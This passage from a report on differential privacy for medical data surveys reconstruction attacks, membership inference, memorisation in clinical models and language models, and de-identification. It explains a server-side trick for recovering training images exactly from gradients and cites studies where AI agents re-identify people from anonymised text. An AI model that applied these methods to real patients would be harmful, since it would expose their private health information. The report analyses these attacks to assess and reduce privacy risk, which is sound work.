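- **HAM10000** has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The model decides whether a lesion needs immediate treatment, as 1,954 of them do.
- **MSD Liver** has 131 CT scans, on which the model outlines the liver and any tumours.

Ziller and colleagues considered three attackers. The worst-case attacker controls the training settings and already has the target image, so they only have to match it to the model. The relaxed attacker does not have the image, but has a method that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and must decide which happened. The researchers calculated upper limits on success for these two attackers.

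They tested the third, "realistic" attacker in an experiment. This attacker runs the central server in federated learning and can choose the network and settings, but knows nothing about the images' content. The server puts an extra layer at the front of the network and makes each hospital train on one image at a time. The layer multiplies the pixels *x* by weights and adds a constant *b*. The gradient for the weights is then the gradient for *b* multiplied by *x*, so dividing one by the other returns the image exactly:

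x = (gradient for the weights) / (gradient for b)

In the next table, the score for the first two datasets is Matthews correlation, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for perfect predictions. For the liver scans, it is the Dice score, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps the correct one. The tested attack counted as successful if a reconstruction was more than 80% similar to the original on a standard scale.

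| Dataset | ε | Score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Tested attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13.18% | 3.96% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.5% | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8% | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
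| | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver | 1 | liver 42.8%, tumour 1.0% | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
| | 8 | liver 74.7%, tumour 3.0% | 17.96% | 3.68% | 0% |
| | 20 | liver 79.1%, tumour 5.6% | 74.24% | 27.37% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | liver 91.2%, tumour 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | liver 91.6%, tumour 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 8, the model could barely find liver tumours, although it was poor at this even when trained without differential privacy. At privacy budgets of a billion or more, all the models performed about as well as unprotected ones, and the tested attack still failed. Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train models on sensitive data without any differential privacy.

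The low limits at ε = 1 and ε = 8 seem to assume that the attacker starts with a random guess among all the images in the dataset. For HAM10000, that guess has a 0.01% chance of being right, and multiplying this by e¹ gives the 0.03% in the table. An attacker who has narrowed the search to two candidates starts at 50% and can reach a much higher chance of success with the same ε.

### Why so little noise can hide an image

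A simplified calculation shows how the attack can fail at ε = 10⁹. Suppose an image has 224 × 224 pixels and clipping has shortened its gradient to length 1. The gradient consists of 50,176 numbers, so each has a typical size of about 0.0045. In the attack on the skin photographs, the noise added to each number had a standard deviation of 0.02, more than four times that size, so the reconstruction looks like static.

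Someone who already has the image can compare all 50,176 numbers with it at once. In the direction of the image, the signal has a length of 1 and the noise is still 0.02, so the signal is 50 times as large as the noise. The noise that ruins the reconstruction therefore does almost nothing to hide whether the image was used.

Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, uses randomised response to show that the protection a given ε provides depends on the number of possible answers. With two possible answers and an ε of 1.1, the method reports the true answer 75% of the time. With 3,790 possible answers and the same ε, it reports a false answer 99.92% of the time, and ε must rise to 9.3 for 75% of reported answers to be true. A privacy budget that hides a detailed image may therefore fail to hide a yes-or-no diagnosis.

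Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, worked out where protection against reconstruction ends. They measured the budget by ρ, the unit of the variant that the US Census Bureau used. An ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a ρ of about 1, and for enormous budgets ρ and ε are nearly equal. They proved a lower limit on the error of any reconstruction, even by an attacker who knows all the other records. If a record consists of *d* independent, normally distributed values, the limit simplifies to

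error ≥ e^(−2ρ/d)

where 1 is the error of an attacker who learns nothing. With ρ at a tenth of *d*, the error is at least 82%. With ρ at three times *d*, the limit falls to 0.2%, which rules out almost nothing. They also built an attack on linear regression that succeeds once ρ is well above *d*, so for this kind of model the limit is close to what attackers can actually do.

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a budget of a billion is more than 6,000 times too large for this protection. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that the threshold depends on the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the real threshold is lower still. For scans that all show the same organ from the same angle, the number of dimensions could be far below the number of pixels.

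### Whether weak privacy should be the default

Ziller and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that one attack failed at budgets where others could in theory succeed. Their attacker used one noisy gradient at a time. Training the skin model took 100 passes through the data, so an attacker who recognised and averaged the gradients of the same photograph could reduce the noise up to tenfold. The tested attack began to work on the liver scans at ε = 10¹⁵, where it reconstructed 39% of the images with an error below 10%. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may do better and warn against using arbitrarily high budgets.

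Other kinds of model can leak training data at much smaller budgets. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) reports reconstructions of tabular records that were clearly better than chance at ε = 1 and ε = 5.

The attack also needs unusual conditions. With the normal batch size of 3,328, it recovered fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images even without differential privacy. A hospital that inspected the network could also notice the extra layer. A hospital that trains a model on its own and publishes only the finished parameters never sends anyone the gradients that the attack uses.

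Such large budgets may be less necessary than the results suggest. Ziller and colleagues trained every model from scratch, partly because any patient scans used for pretraining would need protection too. But in the chest X-ray studies, models that started from pretrained weights kept most of their accuracy at an ε of 1 to 8. A hospital with a suitable pretrained model can often train a useful model with a meaningful privacy guarantee.

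Researchers disagree about the use of large privacy budgets. Cyffers argues that criticising them drives data holders towards methods with no proven privacy guarantee, whose risks are just as hard to estimate but less visible. Some evidence supports this view. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues cite work in which differential privacy with budgets well above 1,000 withstood membership attacks better than unproven defences did.

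However, *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) argues that data holders may use the term "differential privacy" to imply a guarantee that a large ε does not give. It quotes the method's developers, who wrote that a large ε can "allow for a form of privacy theatre".

Adding a little noise is better than adding none, because it stops at least one known attack and barely reduces accuracy. But a hospital that does this should tell patients which attacks it has tested the model against. Calling the model "differentially private" would suggest a protection against membership inference that does not exist at ε = 10⁹.

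### How data holders choose ε

Most developers choose a privacy budget (ε) by convention. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), a biomedical study, adopts three tiers from Google researchers: strong guarantees up to ε = 1, a practical compromise up to 10, and high vulnerability above that. Ziller and colleagues used 1 and 8 because those values are standard in the literature, and describe their choice as arbitrary. Israel's health ministry used 9.98, just inside the second tier.

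These tiers don't account for what an attacker could learn or how the noise works. For methods with Gaussian noise, Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, recommend setting the privacy parameter μ to a fifth of the ε one would accept under pure differential privacy, or to a third if rare events don't matter. Rare events usually do matter in health data, because they can include an attacker identifying a few patients with great confidence.

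De Fondeville describes a "privacy-first" strategy, in which the data holder decides on an acceptable risk before looking at accuracy. This risk is measured as relative disclosure risk, the largest factor by which a release can raise an attacker's initial belief. Doctors use relative risk in the same sense when they say smoking multiplies the risk of a disease.

For the HIV registry, the bound from the start of this section can be turned around. To keep a suspicion of *p* from growing beyond *q*, pure differential privacy needs

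ε ≤ ln[ q × (1 − p) / (p × (1 − q)) ]

Suppose the registry wants an attacker's 1% suspicion about a patient to stay below 5%, a relative risk of 5. It can then use a total ε of 1.65, or 0.165 a year if it publishes annually for ten years. The same total would let a 20% suspicion grow to 57%, so the registry also has to decide how strong an initial suspicion to plan for.

A collection of ordinary chest X-rays is different, because being in it reveals little about a person. The collection's holder might reasonably accept a larger ε and concentrate on preventing reconstruction, provided the budget covers all of a patient's images. If the results are too inaccurate at the largest ε the holder can justify, it can collect more data, publish fewer results or let only vetted researchers use the model.

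## Whether attacks on medical models succeed in practice

A hospital that uses differential privacy gives up some accuracy, which is worthwhile only if its patients would otherwise be at risk. Researchers have identified patients in released records and inferred patients' genes from a warfarin dosing model. But nobody knows how often attackers attempt such attacks outside research, or how often they would succeed against a well-trained medical model.

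### The case that the risk is low

A 2011 systematic review by Khaled El Emam and colleagues covered 14 re-identification attacks on health records and other data. On average, the attackers identified about a quarter of the records. But most of the datasets were small, and only two of the data holders had followed an existing standard for de-identification. One of those two datasets held health records, and the attackers correctly identified 2 of its roughly 15,000 patients.

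Seastedt and colleagues (2022) searched US news reports from 2016 to 2021 and found no case of anyone re-identifying a patient in a public research dataset. They argue that too much privacy protection harms patients, because if hospitals stop sharing data, developers train models on records from a few places and the models work less well for patients elsewhere.

These counts include only reported attacks. An insurer who identified a patient would have no reason to announce it, and the patient might never learn why their application was rejected. Contracts for research data also usually forbid re-identification, which deters the honest researchers who would publish their results. Still, if such attacks were common, a few would probably have surfaced in court cases or leaks.

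Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, make a similar argument about trained models. They reviewed the most cited membership inference attacks on neural networks that classify data, and concluded that these are weak threats under realistic conditions. In their view, an attack counts only if it is affordable and works on a model that a hospital might really use, meaning one that is accurate and does about as well on new patients as on its training data. The attacker's accusations must also be reliable, which they measure by precision:

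precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here *p* is the share of the attacker's candidates who were in the training data, TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false-alarm rate. Suppose *p* is 10% and an attacker detects 2% of the training patients with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The precision is then 69%, so nearly a third of the people the attacker names were not in the data. Jebreel and colleagues ask for a precision of at least 95%, which here would require a detection rate at least 171 times the false-alarm rate.

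That standard is demanding, since an employer whose suspicion about an applicant rises from 10% to 69% may well reject the applicant without waiting for 95%. Jebreel and colleagues also argue that an attacker can't be certain of a patient's diagnosis unless the training data cover a whole population, because someone else might share the known details. But they accept that membership alone reveals the diagnosis in a dataset such as an HIV registry, and they cite evidence that a few records can remain exposed in a model that is safe for most.

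### Learning medicine or remembering a patient

Some newer models learn from whole medical histories, each recorded as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. They predict the next code much as a language model predicts the next word. A user can enter the start of a patient's history and let the model continue it. If the model has memorised that patient's record, the continuation might reveal the rest.

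A correct prediction doesn't prove that a model has memorised a patient's record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss, for whom a good model should suggest tuberculosis. It would be memorisation if the model suggested tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain, merely because that patient's training record included the disease.

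They devised six tests and tried them on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital.

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Compared generated histories with the patients' real ones | Closer with longer prompts, but the best matches were mostly routine blood tests |
| Sensitive diagnosis | Left a stigmatised diagnosis out of the prompt and checked whether the model generated it | No patients flagged from age alone, more as prompts grew |
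| Internal data | Looked for sensitive diagnoses in the numbers the model uses to represent a patient | About chance |
| Membership | Compared the model's confidence on training patients and others | No significant difference |
| Changed details | Changed the patient's age and checked whether the diagnosis disappeared | Similar predictions at nearby ages in the examples shown |
| Rare patients | Entered codes that appear only once in the data | Two worrying cases |

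Given the first 50 codes of each patient's history, the model flagged 202 patients as having a mental health condition. It was right about 72% of them, but it found only 11% of the patients who had one. An attacker who has 50 codes from someone's record already knows a lot about that person.

Cases were hardest to judge when the prompt contained no obvious clue. For a 48-year-old with a history of falls, the model generated alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues treated this as suspicious, but heavy drinkers often fall, and the model could have learned that from other patients. Changing the age in the prompt can't show whether it did, because real medical risks also vary with age. In the two worrying cases among rare patients, the codes themselves pointed to the sensitive condition. One code was for sedative dependence, which is already a form of substance abuse.

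### Planted records

A clearer test is to plant information, called a canary, that medical knowledge could not predict. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the letter A or B to each of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV and added it to the end of the patient's record before training. If the model gives the right letter a higher probability than the wrong one for training patients, it must have retained something about them individually.

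The AUROC for recovering the letter was only slightly higher for training patients (54.9%) than for patients whose records the model had never seen (50.0%). To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, Stibbe and colleagues also trained a model for far too long on only 1,000 patients, and the AUROC for that model was 100%.

Stibbe and colleagues ran two further tests on a matching model without planted letters. In the first, they entered up to 400 codes from a patient's history and had the model predict the next 100. Its accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients than for other patients. In the second, they used patients with depression and entered just enough of each history to make it unique, leaving out the diagnosis. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the model's continuations for training patients and 16.8% for other patients. They found no reliable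 way to reconstruct an individual patient's record, but they tested only one fairly small model, and their short prompts may have been too weak to draw out what it had retained.

An auditor can convert such results into a lower limit on ε. Under pure differential privacy, the AUROC for telling the A patients from the B patients can be at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), so an AUROC of 54.9% means that ε is at least 0.2 for the letter. Stibbe and colleagues trained this model without differential privacy, so its ε has no proven upper limit. An ε of 0.2 would indicate excellent privacy if it were an upper limit, but here it reflects only the leakage that their attack found.

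A failed attack gives patients weaker assurance than a proof, which limits how much a model can leak even to attackers who know more or use methods that nobody has invented yet. An attack can only establish a minimum for the leakage. An average can also hide a few badly exposed patients. The AUROC that Stibbe and colleagues reported would be about the same if the model had memorised the letters of 5% of patients perfectly and learned nothing about the rest. They checked for this and found few letters that the model recovered with high confidence, but other audits often report only the average.

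A privacy proof applies only if the software does what the proof assumes. Annamalai and colleagues found such a mismatch when their attacks showed that shuffled training leaked more than its stated ε allowed. Auditing is therefore useful even for a model with a formal guarantee, because one successful attack can reveal an unnoticed mistake in the code.

### Audits by AI agents

Many hospitals have nobody who can audit a model. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested whether AI agents could do it. Each agent received a trained model, a patient dataset and written instructions with pseudocode for four tests, and had to write and run the programs itself. The models predicted breast cancer or death in intensive care.

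Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs correctly, while the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The 54 runs cost about $47 in total. The agents followed a set procedure, so the experiment doesn't show that they could discover a new weakness. At this price, a small hospital can afford routine checks, but an attacker can also afford to use the same agents.

The membership attack on these models was right for 50% to 52% of people, when guessing would give 50%. The test covered at most 400 people per model, too few to distinguish 52% from chance or to find a handful of exposed patients. Membership inference makes up only a quarter of the overall security score, which mostly reflects whether someone can trick the model with altered inputs and whether its predicted probabilities are accurate. One of the intensive-care models scored 55.6 out of 100 and was rated "not recommended",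 although the membership attack on it barely worked. For a hospital assessing privacy, the membership inference result is therefore more useful than the overall score.

### Images and simple models

Ziller and colleagues reconstructed images during federated training, but the other evidence on medical images mostly concerns whether an attacker can tell that a record was in the training data. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, cites a large audit that tested imaging models record by record. Some patient groups were over-represented among the most exposed, partly because of their sizes. The study also cites findings that models that generate medical images memorise rare and distinctive images most.

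Attacks on image generators are still improving. Images with a lot of fine detail are hard for a model to reproduce whether or not they were in the training data, which made earlier attacks less accurate. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that corrects for how hard each image is to reproduce and that beat earlier attacks on several medical datasets. A developer who had tested a generator against only the earlier attacks would have underestimated the risk.

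Simple models are not automatically safer. According to *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026), an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a patient's record from a logistic regression by solving an equation. The researchers also attacked such models to find out which groups of patients had supplied the training data. Identifying the group can matter to individuals when it consists of the participants in a small study or the patients of one hospital.

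### Language models trained on doctors' notes

Models trained on free text can leak much more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained a version of Llama 3, an open language model, to diagnose diseases from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale New Haven Health. They left names and dates in the records to see what the model would retain. When they entered part of each training record, the model's continuations contained 3,192 identifiers that also appeared in that patient's notes (2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations).

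Li and colleagues then read 200 of the outputs that most resembled the originals. They found another 98 sensitive details, such as a history of alcohol abuse or a death in the family, that are not on standard lists of identifiers, so removing names before training would not have removed them.

Some of the overlap is harmless, because hospital notes repeat standard phrases and a model can guess an age from the context. With a prompt of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), 28% of the outputs reproduced a passage of at least 30 tokens from the record, compared with 7% before the model was trained on any Yale data. To use these prompts, an attacker would also need to have part of the patient's notes already.

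In a second model that Li and colleagues trained, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnoses for new patients kept improving until the seventh. A developer who stopped training at the most accurate point would still have released a model that had memorised parts of its training records. This weakens the sceptical argument, raised by Jebreel and colleagues, that membership attacks work best on overfitted models, which developers try to avoid anyway.

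Memorisation can also harm patients without any attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) cites work by Knolle and colleagues, who found that a model's predictions for people in its training data lean towards their health when the data was collected. The model might therefore predict that someone who has since fallen ill is healthier than they are.

### Language models and de-identified notes

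Hospitals also share the notes themselves after software has removed the identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared such software with general language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. Trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of them, and TiDE, a system from Stanford, found 75.9%, although TiDE ran without the list of known patient details it normally uses.

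Even 96.0% left 211 identifiers in the notes, or about two per note. Of these, 61 were local terms, such as the name of a building or "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. When Palacios and colleagues told the model to look for four kinds of local term, it missed only 13 of the 61.

The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these, all from the ten notes with the most disagreements, and confirmed that all 49 were real identifiers. Developers normally measure de-identification software against human annotations, so a system with a nearly perfect score may still leave in identifiers that the annotators overlooked.

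Software that finds names in medical notes can also fail when it moves to another hospital. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model trained on one set of notes that found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from elsewhere. Simple dictionary tools found 97%.

Attackers can use language models too. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the identifiers from 222,949 notes at a New York hospital with Philter, a widely used program. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a rich or poor area, and the year and month of the note. Their simulated attacker looked up the predicted facts in a complete list of patients and picked one of the matches at random. At best, this identified 0.34% of patients,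 37 times the rate for an attacker who guessed the most common values.

Jiang and colleagues apply this rate to 278 million urban Americans and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people, but this attack would correctly identify at most about 5,760 people on average in a population of any size. The six facts have only 5,760 possible combinations, and an attacker who picks at random among everyone who shares a combination will average one correct pick per combination, however many people share it. But a note can also mention an unusual job or hobby, and an attacker who used such details could narrow the search much further.

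In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) tried to match the notes of heart-failure patients in New York to a table of personal details. After the best of three de-identification programs had masked everything it recognised, their model still picked the right person from a database of several thousand for 9% of notes. They had chosen notes that originally contained many identifiers, so the model would probably do worse on typical notes.

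Neither of these tests let the attacker search the web. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) gave AI agents a search engine and 822 invented interviews, each based on a real person with a public web page. The best agents named the right person in about 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then masked names, places and organisations in a sample of interviews where agents had identified the person, and at least one agent still did so in 85.3% of them.

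Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that their agent identified users of an online forum from their posts, which would take a skilled investigator hours per person. Most patients are less visible online than these users, and Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43 of 1,250 real anonymised interviews. None of this shows how an agent would do with real clinical notes, but agents do make attacks less work. Sweeney matched newspaper stories to hospital records by similar detective work, and an agent could repeat it for thousands of patients, so past counts of re-identified patients are a poor guide to future risk.

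### Attacks on models with differential privacy

Mohammadi and colleagues list 17 studies that attacked medical models or data releases protected by differential privacy. Training with DP-SGD generally made membership inference less successful, even at moderate values of ε. Some attacks still worked when the noise was weak or the clipping was loose. One study found more leakage from small networks and from data in which some diagnoses were much rarer than others. In federated learning, the noise made reconstructed images much worse but did not always remove every trace of the original.

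These successful attacks don't contradict the guarantee, since a large ε permits considerable leakage and some attacks, such as the one on the warfarin model, rely on general medical patterns. But few of the studies used the same attack, so it is hard to say how much protection a hospital gains by lowering ε from, for example, 8 to 1.

How much accuracy a hospital should give up therefore depends on what it plans to release. If outsiders can query but not download a model trained on hundreds of thousands of coded records, the leakage researchers have measured is too small to justify a large loss of accuracy. The case for differential privacy is much stronger for a model trained on doctors' notes or on a small registry of people with a stigmatised disease. It is also stronger when the hospital publishes the model's parameters, because it cannot take them back if someone later invents a better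 attack.

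## What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy limits what others can learn about a patient because her record is in the data. It doesn't stop them from learning about her in other ways, and it doesn't protect the records themselves.

### Facts about a whole population

A study's findings can reveal something about people who never took part, as in the earlier smoking example. Differential privacy researchers don't regard this as a breach. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) write in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that calling it one would "define science to be a privacy attack".

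A study of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters predicted their race from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census counts as with the 2010 counts. Bun and colleagues, defending the US Census Bureau against the study, saw this as a success because differential privacy is meant to preserve patterns in a population. They point out that a voter who moves across the country gets a different prediction, so the prediction doesn't reveal what that voter wrote on a census form.

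Differential privacy does not prevent inferences about a person from other people's records. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, are uneasy about this because an accurate inference can still disclose something private. But if every such inference counted as a breach, every useful medical finding would count as one too. For this reason, *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) argues against measuring privacy by comparing what an attacker knows before and after a release.

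The warfarin study is a medical example of this dispute. Fredrikson and colleagues treated guessing a patient's genes from the dosing model as a danger to genetic privacy. They tested differential privacy against it partly because other researchers had proposed the method for hiding patients' diseases. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, responded to attacks of this kind in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. Two months later, in comments under *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* by Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, he doubted that a finding violates your privacy "if we would learn this with or without your data".

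By that standard, most of the warfarin attack was not a breach. It worked almost as well on patients outside the training data, and it was only about five percentage points less accurate than a model built specifically to predict the gene. The attack was slightly more accurate for patients in the training data because of their own records, and differential privacy limits that extra accuracy.

McSherry is right about what the guarantee covers, but this is little comfort to a patient whose employer guesses her genes from a model. She could not have prevented it by staying out of the study. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, point out that someone worried about such a model would have to persuade other people not to take part. An ethics committee is better placed than any one patient to decide whether a study should produce the model. Patients also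 have some protection if their doses stay confidential, because the attacker needs the dose to guess the gene. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access to the model when usefulness and privacy conflict this directly.

### Relatives and infections

Tschantz and colleagues imagine a woman, Ada, and her son Byron, who both join a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Byron inherited half his genes from Ada, so his record contains information about her. If the survey protects each record at ε = 1, the two records together can reveal as much about Ada as one record at ε = 2. Suppose nobody else in the survey is related to Ada, and an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that she has the disease. Her own record can raise that estimate to at most 23%, but the two records together can raise it to 45%.

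Since 2011, several computer scientists have argued that differential privacy works only if the records are independent. In a post, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal gave the example of someone who infers a person's susceptibility to a contagious disease because close relatives are in the data. McSherry replied that the guarantee never depended on independence. It covers data that come from a person, but not everything in the dataset about that person. He also questioned whether anyone has the right to keep a relative's genome out of a database to protect their own.

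Tschantz and colleagues showed that the two sides were using different meanings of privacy. Differential privacy limits how much changing Ada's record can change the result, whatever the other records contain. Only under extra assumptions, such as that the records are independent, does it also limit how strongly the result is associated with her health.

A data holder can protect a family by treating it as a single unit. For a family of four, a total ε of 1 leaves 0.25 per person, which requires four times as much noise. Grouping people this way doesn't work for an epidemic. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, note that one contagious person could have affected every other record. The data holder would have to treat the whole population as one group, which would make the results useless.

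Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala designed an alternative definition, Pufferfish, for data like these. The data holder first lists pairs of secrets, such as "Ada was infected" and "Ada was not infected". The holder also lists the assumptions an attacker might make about how the data arose, such as how easily the infection spreads within a household. For every pair of secrets *s₁* and *s₂*, every assumption *θ* and every possible result *ω*, the procedure must satisfy

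Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ]

This looks like the original definition, but the probabilities now also account for how the data arose. The release can multiply the attacker's odds on Ada's infection by at most e^ε, even counting what her relatives' records reveal. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker whose assumptions aren't on the list.

Bai and colleagues showed that Pufferfish can fail completely when a data holder publishes more than once. In a small version of one of their examples, three patients each have a 50% chance of having a disease, independently of the others. The procedure tosses a coin and publishes one of two true statements:

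- whether patients 2 and 3 each have the same diagnosis as patient 1
- whether the number of patients with the disease is odd or even.

Either statement alone leaves every patient's chance at 50%, so a single release has a Pufferfish ε of zero. Suppose the first release shows that patient 3 has the same diagnosis as patient 1 and patient 2 has a different one. Then either patients 1 and 3 have the disease, or only patient 2 does. If a later release shows that the number of cases is even, the attacker knows all three diagnoses. On average, the attacker needs three releases to learn them. Ordinary differential privacy rules the procedure out at any ε, because changing one diagnosis makes some possible results impossible.

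Bai and colleagues then proved that the procedures must meet further conditions to prevent such failures and make the Pufferfish budgets of several releases add up. If those conditions must also survive post-processing, they have the same form as differential privacy. Kifer, who helped start the criticism of differential privacy for correlated data in 2011, coauthored the proof.

A data holder can therefore use ordinary differential privacy and convert its ε with

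ε_Pufferfish = b × ε + a

Here *b* is the number of entries most closely tied to the secret, and *a* measures how much the secret could affect the rest of the data. Suppose a registry records only whether each person was infected. Ada's household has four members, so *b* is 4. Her infection makes any pattern of infections outside the household at most 22% more likely, so *a* is 0.2. To reach a Pufferfish ε of 1, the registry needs an ordinary ε of 0.2. The noise in a count then has a standard deviation of 7, compared with 1.4 at an ordinary ε of 1. A second release with the same ordinary ε adds only 0.8 to the Pufferfish ε, because *a* is counted once.

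The registry has to estimate *a* from a model of how the disease spreads. If the true value is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the Pufferfish ε for one release rises to at most 1.3, so a mistake of this size weakens the guarantee only moderately. Bai and colleagues tested accuracy on Markov chains, sequences in which each value depends only on the one before. Those tests don't show how accurate statistics from a real infection registry would be.

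### Registries that grow every year

Suppose a cancer registry publishes how many people are living with a rare cancer each year, and some patients stay in the registry for decades. If it spreads a lifetime budget of ε = 1 over 20 years, each year's count needs as much noise as in the earlier twenty-table example, with a standard deviation of 28. After that, it can publish nothing more about the patients who have been in the registry from the start. If it instead renews a budget of 1 every year, those patients have a total ε of 20 after 20 years.

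The registry can avoid much of this by counting new diagnoses instead. Each patient then appears in only one year's count, so the registry can use the full ε of 1 every year, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. Adding up 20 years of these counts gives the number of people ever diagnosed, with a noise standard deviation of about 6. But this doesn't help researchers who want to follow the same patients' blood tests or treatments for many years.

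Outsiders who can query a database can also use up its privacy budget. The blog post *Denying the Service of a Differentially Private Database* (2016) discusses this weakness. Someone could ask worthless questions until the database has to stop answering, and researchers with serious questions would then get no answers. The data holder can prevent this by vetting users and giving each a share of the budget, but the shares will be small if there are many users.

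Rahimian, Panny and Joshi (2026), in *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare*, propose ledgers that record how much privacy budget health systems have spent. They note that existing medical work includes little on how risk adds up when patients take part repeatedly, attend several institutions or have relatives in the data. To track one patient's total across hospitals, a ledger would have to link her records from each of them, and those links would themselves need protection.

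Researchers would reply that the budget only makes an existing problem visible. Other methods also reveal more with each release, as the reconstruction attacks showed, but they don't give a registry a running total it can use to decide when to stop.

### Theft, insiders and misuse

Adding noise to a hospital's published statistics doesn't protect anyone if thieves copy the database itself. *Inference Control*, a chapter on the security of statistical data, mentions multiple scandals in which poorly anonymised medical data were leaked or sold. Adding noise to UK Biobank's published statistics would not have stopped the 2026 leak of its volunteers' records.

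Differential privacy doesn't stop a hospital employee with access to the records from looking up a neighbour. It can reduce the number of people who need that access, because a planner who only wants totals can use a system that gives noisy answers. The hospital still needs ordinary security, such as encryption, passwords and logs of who opened which record.

An insurer can also use an accurate finding in ways that harm patients. Rahimian and colleagues describe a patient with a heart condition who is deciding whether to join a clinical trial. A stroke would cost the insurer $30,000, and the condition raises the patient's risk of one by two percentage points, so an insurer who learned of the condition would charge $600 more. Rahimian and colleagues calculate that if the researchers analyse the trial at ε = 1, taking part can raise the premium by only about $5. That calculation covers only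 what the insurer learns from the patient's participation. If the insurer already knows about the condition from an old claim, and the trial reveals how dangerous it is, the patient may pay the full $600 without having taken part, and only a rule on how insurers set premiums would prevent that.

### Mistakes in the code

A privacy proof can fail if someone miscalculates the sensitivity, as with Israel's birth data, or because of ordinary computer arithmetic. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that a simple program for adding Laplace noise can produce some results from a true count of 12 that it could never produce from 11, because computers store decimals with limited precision. Anyone who sees such a result knows the true count was not 11. Programmers can avoid this by using whole-number noise and exact arithmetic.

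Tschantz and colleagues cite researchers who look for programming mistakes with statistical tests, much like the tests that exposed the weaker privacy of shuffled training. At ε = 1, a correct program that adds Laplace noise to a count publishes a number above 12 in 50% of runs when the true count is 12, and in 18% when it is 11. If the programmer mistakenly halves the noise, the first figure stays at 50% but the second falls to 7%. The ratio between them is then about 7, which exceeds the guarantee's limit of about 2.7.

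Outsiders who want to run such a test may not know which ε to check. Tschantz and colleagues mention a team that tried to work out Apple's ε from compiled code and settings files on Mac computers. A hospital can make checking much easier by publishing its code, ε and δ.

### Two broader critiques

Some critics think differential privacy is the wrong tool for most data. *Fool's Gold* (Bambauer, Muralidhar and Sarathy, 2014) imagines a hospital doctor who has seen several cases of a rare infection carried by mosquitoes. The doctor asks a differentially private state database how many cases there were in earlier years and gets absurd answers, some of them negative. The paper argues that data holders must choose between useless answers and a privacy budget so large that it protects nobody.

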